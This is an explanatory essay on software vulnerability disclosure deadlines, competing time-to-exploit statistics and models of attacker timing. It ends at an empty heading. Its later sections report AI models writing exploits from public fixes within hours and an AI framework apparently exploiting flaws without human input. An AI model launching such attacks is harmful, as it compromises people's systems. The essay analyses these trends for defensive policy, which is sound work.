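# How shorter exploitation windows change attackers' behaviour and the rules for disclosing software flaws

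## How a software flaw gets from discovery to repair, and where the 90 days come from

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let people do things they should not be able to do, such as read someone else's files or take control of the machine. These mistakes are called vulnerabilities, or flaws, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. Researchers who find a flaw in a company's software usually report it to the company privately and publish it only after a fix is released or an agreed date passes. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, popularized the common limit of 90 days.

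Waiting about 90 days to disclose a flaw makes sense if attackers are slow. AI systems now find flaws, and work out what a fix repairs, faster than people did. Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that Project Zero will cut its own period in steps from 90 days to 30. These changes raise the questions of whether attackers who have less time turn to fast campaigns against many victims at once, and whether the custom of about 90 days of secrecy can survive.

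### The life of a flaw

A programmer introduces the flaw, nearly always by accident, and it ships with the product, where it may remain for years. The research organisation RAND studied more than 200 flaws that were unpublished when their finders began to use them. The flaws' average life expectancy was 6.9 years, according to *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (Federal Times, 2017).

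If the person who discovers a flaw means harm, attacks can start before any fix exists. A flaw that attackers use before its vendor has a fix is called a zero-day, after the number of days the vendor has known about it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* uses the term more broadly, for any flaw without a public fix, whether or not anyone is attacking through it. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), cites a measurement in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public.

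A well-meaning finder reports the flaw to the vendor. They then agree on a period of secrecy, called an embargo. The vendor has to confirm the problem, then write, test and release a fix. The embargo does not stop an attacker who already knows about the flaw, and it cannot prevent someone else from finding it independently, which is called rediscovery.

Publication usually comes after the fix. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructs the public history of 312 flaws and finds that the fix appeared first in 268 of them and the announcement first in only 19. The vendor issues an advisory, and the flaw receives a CVE record, the public catalogue entry that gives it an identifier. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning it is public and usually fixed, but not yet fixed on every machine. Attackers can now read about it too, and a released fix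 also shows them what the vendor changed. For that reason, Project Zero's FAQ (2019) treats a public source-code fix as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw.

Once a fix is released, users still have to install it, and the delay before they do is called the patch gap. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", in which one company has a fix ready but the companies that build its code into their own products have not yet shipped it. Lbath and colleagues note that in large organisations, a fix for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. The exploitation window, the period in which attackers can use a flaw against unprotected machines, therefore opens when the first attacker learns of the flaw and closes on each machine only when the fix is installed, sometimes long after public discussion of the flaw has ended.

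A case from the 1990s illustrates how long that can take. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) examined the incident files of CERT/CC, the coordination centre that has handled reports of flaws since 1988. On 5 February 1996, Jennifer Myers described on a public mailing list a flaw in phf, a directory look-up program that came with two common web servers. The program did not check its input properly, so outsiders could run commands on the server. Advisories with corrections followed within weeks. The first tool that automated the attack appeared in June, but break-ins did not rise much until August, six months after the correction, and they continued until November 1998.

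These files contain only the break-ins that victims chose to report, so they understate the total, but they show the order of events more clearly. Nearly all the reported intrusions came after the release of the automated tool, which let people with little skill join in. Two years later, these intruders were still finding unrepaired servers. For two other flaws in the same study, one in mail software and one in address look-up software, an automated tool appeared about two months after publication. A second flaw in the same mail software was an exception. The software's maintainers released a fix on 10 July 1998 without describing the exact problem, and six days later an anonymous message gave the details along with a working tool.

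### From full disclosure to a deadline

In the early years of networked computers, users who found a flaw usually reported it privately to the vendor or to CERT/CC, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the flaw once a fix existed. Schneier (2001), a cryptographer writing in his own newsletter, pointed out that vendors had no reason to hurry because flaws were not published until they were fixed. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to make them public.

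Full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw in detail to everyone at once, grew out of that frustration. Its main venue was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Hackers also earned a reputation by posting there, and *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of the 1990s underground, lists open publication among the ways they came to be accepted as trustworthy professionals. Rauch, one of the people behind the site that ran the list, argued for full disclosure in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999). Rauch objected to quiet reporting partly because the honest finder may not be the first, since attackers sometimes hold an exploit for months or years before the vendor hears anything. Rauch also complained that exploits kept turning up between the report and the fix, either because the secret leaked or because someone else had found the same flaw.

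Vendors disagreed. In October 2001, after a year in which several worms (malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves) had done heavy damage, Culp (2001), who ran Microsoft's security response centre, published *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He blamed researchers for publishing step-by-step instructions and pointed out that the worms used the published techniques, in some cases down to the same file names. The usual defence of publication was that details would frighten administrators into acting. Culp replied that this had failed, because fixes had been available for up to a year and few people had installed them.

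Schneier answered that hiding details would bring back the old inaction. But he agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible, and he thought vendors deserved a few weeks' notice and a publication date that the researcher would then keep. Rauch had also written that many people on Bugtraq told the vendor first. The two camps were therefore closer on the order of events than their language suggested, but they still disagreed about who would set the date.

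By then CERT/CC had set a disclosure deadline, a date on which the finder publishes a flaw with or without a fix. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted to Bugtraq, announced that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the first report, with exceptions for active attacks and unusually hard repairs. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day period. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter period would not realistically help. It also explains that CERT/CC publishes flaws rather than staying silent because researchers who see no responsible outlet tend to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

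The Zero Day Initiative, which pays independent researchers for flaws and passes them on to vendors, at first set no deadline for fixes and accumulated about 120 unfixed reports, some three years old. It then gave vendors six months, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. It later cut this to 120 days, and Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, says the cut helped reduce the time vendors took.

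Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) criticised vendors for invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes, sometimes for years, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely deployed software. Google's Project Zero started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline. The number did not come from a calculation. Google (2015) called it a middle-of-the-road choice between CERT/CC's 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative's 120, and considered it reasonable for the state of the industry at the time.

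Project Zero soon drew criticism for publishing a flaw in a Microsoft product when Microsoft had a fix nearly ready. Google then added a 14-day grace period for vendors who could name a release date just past the deadline. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, thought the change reasonable because it kept the main message, "patch quickly, or someone will exploit the vulnerability". Google kept its seven-day limit for flaws already under attack.

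Project Zero then changed its publication rule twice. Until the end of 2019, it could publish as soon as its researchers judged that the vendor had fixed the flaw. From 2020 it waited the full 90 days in every case, hoping that vendors would fix flaws early so that users had more time to install the fixes (Willis, 2020). Vendors did not get noticeably faster, and they still objected that details came out before most users had the fix. Willis (2021) therefore announced the "90 + 30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and then users 30 more to install it. The table shows when Project Zero would publish the technical details, in days from its report.

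| What the vendor does | 2019 rule | 2020 rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 20 | day 20 | day 90 | day 50 |
| Releases a fix on day 85 | day 85 | day 90 | day 115 |
| Obtains a grace period, releases a fix on day 100 | some time after the fix | day 100 | day 120 |
| Releases no fix and has no grace period | after day 90, at the researcher's discretion | day 90 | day 90 |

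The 2021 rule slowed publication, and Project Zero meant it to be temporary. Willis expected to move to 84 + 28 days in 2022 (multiples of seven keep deadlines off weekends) and to keep shortening the periods after that. Instead, the rule stayed at 90 + 30 days until November 2026.

### Who gains from a deadline

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor time to write and test a fix before the public learns of the flaw, and a date to plan around. It gives the finder some leverage over the vendor, which matters a lot when the reward is public credit or a bounty. Users should get the fix sooner. If there is no fix, they at least learn enough to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. The people who run and guard networks can use the published details to check that a fix works and to recognise attacks.

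Project Zero's deadlines have a good record on speed. Before 2014, when Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a fix. These are Project Zero's own numbers about its own reports, and it acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so some of the improvement may reflect that priority rather than faster repair overall.

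The quality of fixes is a weaker point, because a vendor in a hurry may repair only the case in the report and leave closely related flaws in place. Willis admitted in 2020 that an emphasis on speed could make this risk worse, and Gorenc complained in 2022 that fixes were getting worse. The Zero Day Initiative now allows only 30 to 90 days, depending on severity, when a faulty fix fails to remove a flaw.

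The oldest objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one part of an exploit chain, that turning one into a practical attack takes substantial further work, and that anyone able to do this work could have found another way in. This argument was strong when skilled labour was expensive, but it weakens as that labour gets cheaper. The argument for keeping flaws secret weakens too.

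### What an embargo of 90 days takes for granted

The 90-day custom rests on four assumptions: few people find flaws, others are unlikely to find the same flaw, building an exploit takes time, and users install fixes before attackers are ready. Security researcher Himanshu Anand lists slightly different assumptions, including that the vendor has a comfortable head start on writing the fix. He argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that none of the assumptions on his list still holds.

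For a long time, few people found software flaws simply because of the labour involved. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) describes the search for flaws as slow, expensive work for skilled people, and counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024. The small number of finders also keeps the number of reports at a level vendors can handle, and 90 days is a realistic target only if a vendor is not facing hundreds of reports at once.

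Even when many people are looking for flaws, they may be looking in different places, so others won't necessarily find the same one. Estimates of how often they do are low (Lbath and colleagues cite one of 5.7% a year), which justifies some waiting. But Project Zero never assumed the risk was zero, and it introduced its deadline partly because attackers repeatedly turned out to have flaws it had just reported. A 90-day deadline therefore makes sense only if the risk of rediscovery is moderate. If nobody else ever found the flaw, the vendor could take as long as it liked, and if somebody always did within a week, the embargo would mostly keep users uninformed.

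The time it takes to build an exploit is the best documented of the four for the years before AI. RAND found that professionals took a median of 22 days to get from finding a flaw to a fully working exploit. The 1990s cases, where weeks or months passed before anyone automated an attack, are consistent with this. But half of the exploits RAND studied took 22 days or less, and the mail-server flaw of 1998 took six.

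The rule assumes that users install fixes before attackers are ready, which was doubtful from the start. Culp's worms and the phf break-ins both hit machines whose owners had had months to repair them. Slow users were often safe because attackers were slow too, or not interested. The 30 days added in 2021 depend on this assumption more than any other part of the rule does. During that month the fix is already public and only Project Zero's description of the flaw is missing, so the delay holds back only attackers who cannot work out the flaw from the fix. Project Zero itself wrote that attackers who study fixes soon learn the full details, even when vendor and researcher withhold them.

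## What the records show about the time from disclosure to attack

The 90-day custom is based on the assumption that attackers need time. Security firms and researchers measure that time as the time-to-exploit, the number of days from a starting point to the first observed attack. Some count from the publication of the flaw and others from the release of its fix. The number is negative if the attack came first. Most measurements use a known-exploited list, a catalogue of flaws with evidence of real attacks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps one such list, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a longer one.

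The most widely quoted figures show the time from disclosure to attack falling to zero or below. In a November 2026 review, Lbath and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), find that it has hardly changed since 2022. Both findings can be right, because the publishers measure the time between different events and count different flaws.

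### Counting from the fix

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for paying clients, publishes the best-known series, which tracks the mean number of days from the vendor's release of a fix to the first known attack. Lbath and colleagues give a mean of 63 days for 2018 and 2019. The mean later fell from 32 days to 5 for flaws that became public in 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts it at −1 day for 2024, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the latest edition of Mandiant's annual report, estimates −7 days for 2025.

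A mean of −7 days means that the first attack came a week before the fix on average, but the timing for a typical flaw may be different. If attackers first use one flaw 40 days before its fix, a second 1 day before and a third 20 days after, the mean is −7. The mean is also −7 if they first use nine of ten flaws on the day of the fix and the tenth 70 days before. The mean alone therefore cannot support the conclusion in *M-Trends 2026* that attacks routinely precede the fix.

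*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant tracked from 2023 were zero-days. Every zero-day lowers the mean time from disclosure to attack, so the mean can fall because defenders notice more zero-days, even if no attacker works faster. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* mentions better detection as one possible reason for the large share of zero-days in 2023.

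Better detection is a less likely reason for the fall after 2023. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, so their number did not grow while the mean fell from 5 days to −7. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's threat research team, warns that these counts may also change as it discovers past incidents.

The dates of the attacks are uncertain too. CPO Magazine notes that victims and vendors often do not publish the date of a first attack, or give only the month or quarter, so the true times are probably shorter than the published ones. Mandiant bases the metrics in its annual report on its investigations of targeted attacks, which probably involve more skilled intruders and more zero-days than everyday attacks do. Google, which owns Mandiant, sells these investigations and a subscription to its threat intelligence,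 so it stands to gain from figures that alarm its customers.

Attacks on zero-days are an argument for short embargoes, since secrecy does not stop attackers who already know the flaw. Attackers were most likely to start exploiting the 41 n-days of 2023 within a month of the fix, and they had exploited nearly all of them within six months. Mandiant also found no consistent link between the public release of an exploit and the timing of attacks.

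### Counting from publication

The steepest fall appears in the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon exploits follow the publication of a flaw. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reproduces the site's data as of 1 July 2026. The data match 3,549 flaws with exploits from ten sources, including CISA's list and two public collections of exploit code. The median time from publication to exploit was 771 days for flaws published in 2018, 68 days for 2021, 5.3 days for 2023 and zero for 2025 and for 2026 so far. The share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of publication rose from 19% to 54%.

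These are times to the first trusted exploit, which may be published code rather than an attack. The sources date exploits in different ways and record whole days, so an exploit that appears hours after publication counts as zero days. The website fits a smooth curve to the medians and forecasts that the median will reach one day in 2028, although the median had already reached zero in 2025.

Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges most of these weaknesses, but also argues in the paper that European product-security law should require continuous defence by AI agents. Mayoral-Vilches's firm, Alias Robotics, sells such agents to defend robots against attack.

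The paper repeats the measurement with the European Union's vulnerability database, counting from publication to the day a flaw entered the catalogue of exploited flaws. The median was 202 days for flaws from 2021, 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023, and it has stayed in single digits since. This is not independent confirmation, because 1,628 of the 1,632 flaws are also on CISA's list. CISA started its list only in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used in February of that year could not be listed until nine months later. Mayoral-Vilches therefore does not rely on the figures for years before the list existed, but the fall from 24 days in 2022 to 5 in 2023 remains.

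VulnCheck's figures are less dramatic. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 flaws the firm added to its list in the first half of 2026, whatever year they date from. Attackers had used 23.43% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80.

Garrity concludes from the shorter median that attacks are coming faster, but the fuller counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) complicate that conclusion. The table groups the flaws by the time from publication to first evidence of an attack. VulnCheck does not label the earlier group of 884 flaws, but it matches the firm's figures for 2025.

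| Time from publication to evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| None: attacked by publication day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

The share of flaws that attackers used within the first month hardly changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in 2026. The median fell because fewer of the newly listed flaws were more than two years old and more were between one month and one year old. Old flaws may have become less attractive to attackers, or the large number of new records may have given attackers more young flaws to choose from. Neither would be evidence that attackers use new flaws sooner.

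VulnCheck sells early warnings about attacks, so it would profit from evidence that attacks are speeding up. Garrity nevertheless calls the effect of AI so far "real but modest". The list also depends on who records flaws and who reports attacks. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, make up a third of the flaws added in 2026, and Garrity links the growth of the list since 2024 partly to firms that began issuing many more CVE records for add-ons to WordPress, the most common of these systems. Seventy-nine organisations were each the first to report an attack on at least one of the 495 flaws. VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of the flaws on its own bait machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

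### More flaws on record, and more of them attacked

The number of known flaws has grown far faster than any measure of attacks. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. In September, CISA cited a projection of 96,000 new records for the year, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At October's pace, the total would have passed that before mid-November.

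Two thirds of the increase came from six organisations that issue records, including Microsoft, Oracle and the developers of the Linux kernel. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after years of growth that never exceeded 1.3-fold. Records from outsiders, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI-assisted searches so far. AI systems are listed as finders in 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026, but this is a minimum because most records do not name a tool.

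More records give attackers more n-days to choose from, though they do not by themselves mean more danger, since many of the new records accompany fixes that vendors have already released. The share of records rated critical or high in severity also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026. Lbath and colleagues still find an increase when they compare records from the same issuers and for the same kinds of flaw.

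The number of attacked flaws has risen too, though the sources disagree about how much. According to Greig, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, reports 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from 11. The researchers attributed the increase to quick, targeted use of serious flaws that already had fixes, rather than to a surge in zero-days.

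VulnCheck added only 10% more flaws to its list in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Garrity also found that around 200 flaws published in that half came under attack within 31 days, close to the figures for the comparison periods in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). By Garrity's measure, 1.4% of all CVE records end up on the list, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

The firms' results may differ because they count different flaws. Rapid7, which sells software and services for finding and fixing security weaknesses, counts only flaws with high severity scores. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* found that the number of newly published flaws of this kind under confirmed attack rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. If attackers are turning to serious flaws in business software, the change would show up clearly in Google's and Rapid7's counts but hardly at all in a list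 with so many flaws in WordPress add-ons.

Google illustrated its findings with a flaw that let attackers into company networks through software from BeyondTrust, a maker of remote-access tools. An AI agent from the security firm Hacktron AI had found the flaw on its own. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of publication and five more within seven days. Some stole data and others installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

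The BeyondTrust case shows that several groups can exploit a new flaw within a week, but not that they do so faster than before. Four days is well within the range that Lbath and colleagues found for every year since 2022. AI's only documented role was in finding the flaw. Across all their data, Google's researchers did find that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation and that hackers are getting better at using it to scan fixes and exploit critical flaws. They were more cautious about why attackers favour n-days, saying that attackers may find it easier to use AI on fixes and announcements than to look for new flaws.

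### The flat record since 2022

Lbath and colleagues measured the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the day CISA added the flaw to its list. They included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, and they left out the most recent records so that every flaw had at least 104 days to reach the list. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, between 24 and 30% of the included flaws were on the list by the day of publication, and that share showed no trend.

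The paper also reports that public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, compared with 1 or 2 days from 2020 to 2025. This seems to contradict the Zero Day Clock, but the Clock covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Public code is also an uncertain guide to attacks, as Mandiant found for 2023, and an attacker who can write an exploit in an afternoon has little reason to wait for someone else's.

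Rapid7 used the same list and found a faster pace. It reports that the median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. The 90-day limit probably explains much of the disagreement. Lbath and colleagues leave out flaws that took longer than 90 days to reach the list. Rapid7 evidently includes them, because a group with a median of 8.5 days can have a mean of 61 only if some flaws take longer than 90. When a group of flaws is recent, its slow cases have not yet reached the list, which lowers the median and mean.

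The review could miss a shift to faster attacks because CISA lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack, and that evidence takes time to reach it. If attacks began in the third hour instead of on the third day, the listing date might not change. The 90-day limit also keeps the review from detecting changes among slower attacks, and CISA's list is narrower than VulnCheck's. The result is therefore strong evidence that the time between publication and official recognition of an attack has not changed much, but weaker evidence about the first hours.

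Researchers at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland wrote the review. NIST runs the US government's National Vulnerability Database and sells no security products, so the review has less commercial interest behind it than any of the other sources here.

### Why the series disagree

The table sets out what each series measures. In the last row, the figures for 2026 cover records up to mid-July.

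| Series | Starts at | Stops at | Flaws it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the fix | First known attack | Flaws under attack that the firm tracks | Mean of 63 days (2018–19), 5 (2023), −7 (2025, estimate) |
| Zero Day Clock, in Mayoral-Vilches | Publication | First trusted exploit | 3,549 attacked flaws, by year of publication | Median of 771 days (2018), 0 (2025) |
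| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of attack | Flaws newly added to its list, of any age | Median of 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | Listing by CISA | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days (each year, 2022–26) |

The time measured for a single flaw can depend on which events are chosen as the start and end. Suppose a vendor releases a fix on 1 March, attackers strike on 3 March, the CVE record appears on 4 March, somebody publishes exploit code on 10 March and CISA lists the flaw on 11 March. Mandiant's method gives 2 days. VulnCheck's gives −1, so the flaw counts as attacked on or before the day its record was published. The Zero Day Clock would give 6 days if the published code is the first exploit its sources record, and Lbath and colleagues' method would give 7. The fix comes 3 days before the CVE record in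 this example, but Mayoral-Vilches cites a study of open-source software in which the median gap was 36 days.

Incomplete records for recent years cause a larger distortion. Suppose vendors publish five flaws on the same day, and attackers first use them 0, 2, 10, 200 and 700 days later. The median is 10 days. A researcher who counts on day 60 sees only the first three attacks and gets a median of 2 days. That median is lower only because the two slowest attacks have not happened yet, so it does not show that attackers have become faster.

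| Researcher counts on | Attacks visible | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 0, 2, 10 | 2 days | 4 days |
| Day 365 | 0, 2, 10, 200 | 6 days | 53 days |
| Day 800 | 0, 2, 10, 200, 700 | 10 days | 182 days |

In any series that groups flaws by year of publication, the latest years leave out slow attacks that have not happened yet. On 1 July 2026, the date of the Zero Day Clock data, the oldest flaw from 2025 had been public for 546 days. The median for 2025 therefore could not have matched the 771 days of 2018, however slowly attackers worked. This does not explain the whole fall, because flaws from 2021 had been public for at least four and a half years, long enough for slow attacks to appear, and their median was already down to 68 days.

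VulnCheck avoids the problem by grouping flaws by the date it listed them, so old flaws that attackers have only just started exploiting still count. But the median can then fall even if attackers treat each flaw exactly as they did before. When vendors publish many more flaws, known flaws become newer on average, so the ones attackers start exploiting also tend to be newer.

All four series also leave out flaws that nobody has seen attackers use. Mayoral-Vilches puts the attacked share at under 1% of all CVE records in recent years, and VulnCheck puts it at 1.4%. A median of zero therefore describes only the few flaws that attackers chose and does not measure the chance that they will choose a given flaw. If attackers took up twice as many flaws at the same speed, every median would stay the same while the danger to users doubled. If they instead stopped taking up old flaws, the medians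 would fall even though nobody faced a new attack. The series also leave out undetected attacks, and more skilled attackers are more likely to escape detection.

### What AI can and cannot account for

Most of the fall came too early for AI to have caused it. By 2023, Mandiant's mean had fallen from 63 days to 5 and the Zero Day Clock's median from 771 days to 5.3. Lbath and colleagues date the first AI agents that found unknown flaws in real software to 2024. In April 2024, in one of the earliest laboratory results on attacks, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws, but Mayoral-Vilches notes that it managed only 7% without the published descriptions. Mayoral-Vilches also concludes that the window had shrunk to days before agents were in use. Better detection, the start of CISA's list and a real increase in human attackers' speed probably all contributed, but the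 published figures don't show how much.

The sources show different trends since 2023. Mandiant's mean fell below zero, the share of flaws attacked by publication day went down in VulnCheck's data, and the review found no change. Even the negative mean is poor evidence that AI is turning fixes into exploits, which is the most common worry about it. Attackers cannot study a fix before it exists, so faster analysis of fixes can bring the mean closer to zero but never below it. A negative mean requires attackers who knew of the flaw before the fix came out. AI could help such attackers by finding new flaws, but Google attributes the increase in 2026 to n-days.

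Laboratory results go well beyond anything in these records. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, used public fixes to write exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from information that was public when each came out. These experiments show that users no longer have weeks to install a fix before a capable attacker can exploit the flaw. They do not show how many attackers work this way, because the researcher chooses the target, pays for the computing and doesn't have to get past anyone's defences.

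AI agents have also carried out real attacks. Markovic (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, that Google and Mandiant had observed an AI framework exploiting flaws with existing fixes without human input. Lbath and colleagues accept that attackers have used such agents but found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to them. To explain the flat record, they suggest that defenders may have kept up with more, and more serious, flaws, or that attackers may not yet use AI at scale or may use it in ways that the lists do not capture. Few public records identify the tool used in a break-in, so AI-run attacks could increase a good deal without changing the medians, as long as they came within the same few days as before.

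## Quiet use or mass attack: the attacker's choice, and the cPanel flaw of 2026

The date of a first attack is little guide to how many victims the attacker goes after. An attacker who knows of a flaw that nobody else has found can use it on a few chosen targets and try to keep it secret, or use it on every machine within reach before a fix arrives.

The argument that shorter windows favour mass exploitation starts from the idea that a secret flaw is an asset. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, put the market value of a new flaw at between $5,000 and $500,000. A flaw loses most of its value once the vendor releases a fix, so if other people are likely to find it soon, the holder should use it sooner. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a mathematical model for this part of the argument, which they built to study when a government should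 use a secret flaw against a rival.

The argument's last step is that a holder in a hurry should also attack more victims, because there is little secrecy left to protect. Axelrod and Iliev do not make this claim, and their model has no variable for the number of victims, so the evidence for mass use has to come from elsewhere.

### When it pays to wait

Axelrod and Iliev consider an attacker who has a working way into a target's computers. Each year, the attacker learns the current stakes (s), meaning how much an attack would be worth now, but knows only the odds of higher or lower stakes later. Persistence (P) is the probability that the method will still work next year if the attacker does not use it, and Stealth (S) is the probability that it will still work if the attacker does. The attacker picks a Threshold (T) and attacks whenever the stakes reach it.

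The value of the method, V, is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Here G(T) is the average gain from an attack at or above the Threshold, and w is a discount rate that makes next year's gains worth less than this year's. The first half of the sum covers years in which the holder attacks, collects the gain and keeps a method that survives with probability S. The second half covers years of waiting, in which it survives with probability P. Solving for V gives:

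V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The best Threshold is the one that gives the highest V. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a fair six-sided die sets the stakes each year, and w is 0.9. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, a holder who attacks on a 3 or higher does so in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time, so V is 3 / 0.52, or 5.77. Attacking every year gives a V of 5.47, and waiting for a 6 gives 2.94. The table shows the lowest roll at which attacking is the better choice, taken from Axelrod and Iliev's calculated values.

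| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest roll at which to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | half of Persistence | 1 (always attack) |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | half of Persistence | 2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | half of Persistence | 3 |
| 1.0 | half of Persistence | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1 (always attack) |

Low Persistence favours early use, because a method that will soon stop working is not worth saving. Low Stealth favours waiting, because an attack is likely to use up the method, so the holder should save it for something important. Better defenders can lower Persistence by finding more flaws and Stealth by noticing more attacks, and these changes have opposite effects on when the holder attacks. When Stealth stays at half of Persistence, as in the upper rows of the table, the effect of Persistence is stronger.

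Axelrod and Iliev apply this reasoning to the trade in zero-days. As more people search for flaws, someone is more likely to rediscover any given one, which lowers its Persistence. Holders then use their flaws sooner, and prices fall. The same would apply if AI systems did the searching.

But the model's result is different for ordinary criminals. A thief who sells stolen card details earns about the same in any year, so the stakes are constant and the best policy is to use the flaw "as soon and as long as possible". A shorter window could therefore bring forward attacks only by attackers who are saving a flaw for a special occasion, mostly governments.

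The paper's own cases fit its model only loosely. Stuxnet, the worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, had low Persistence because it used four zero-days, and good Stealth, since it escaped detection for 17 months. These traits and the high stakes all favoured immediate use. The attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, reached 30,000 workstations, and the company noticed it promptly. Poor Stealth favours waiting, so they explain the timing by high stakes. Iran, they argue, presumably wanted to show that it was not passive. Chinese espionage against American companies continued when the stakes were only moderate, and they suggest that the spies may have expected their methods to have a short life or to go unnoticed.

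Their last case, which involves no computers, is China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a detained trawler captain. China's hold on the market could have lasted for years if it had kept exporting, but afterwards other countries invested in their own production. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes. In all four cases, they estimated the stakes and probabilities after the event, which makes it possible to explain almost any timing.

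Paulson and Griffin argue in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the model's stakes are too vaguely defined to be useful and that it leaves out losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic harm to the United States from the alleged bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. In their simplest alternative, gains and losses stay constant or shrink over time, and the holder should attack at once or never. That choice does not depend on persistence, so a shorter window would not change it. When they let gains rise and fall at random, the best date to attack varied widely.

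### From sooner to wider

The case for early use becomes a case for mass use only if wider attacks are easier to notice. In an invented example, a criminal can earn 10 a month by quietly robbing a few firms through a secret flaw, or 60 in a single month by attacking everyone, after which the flaw is useless. If the flaw has a 90% chance of surviving each month of quiet use, the quiet approach earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, or 100 in total on average. If others find flaws so quickly that the chance falls to 50%, the quiet approach earns only 20, a third of what the mass attack earns.

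The result depends on whether extra victims are worth something to the attacker. A spyware firm whose customer wants to read one politician's phone gains nothing by attacking a million other phones. With less time, it would attack that phone sooner, and the number of victims would stay the same. A ransomware gang can demand a ransom from every victim, so it has much more to gain from a mass attack.

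### How long secret flaws last

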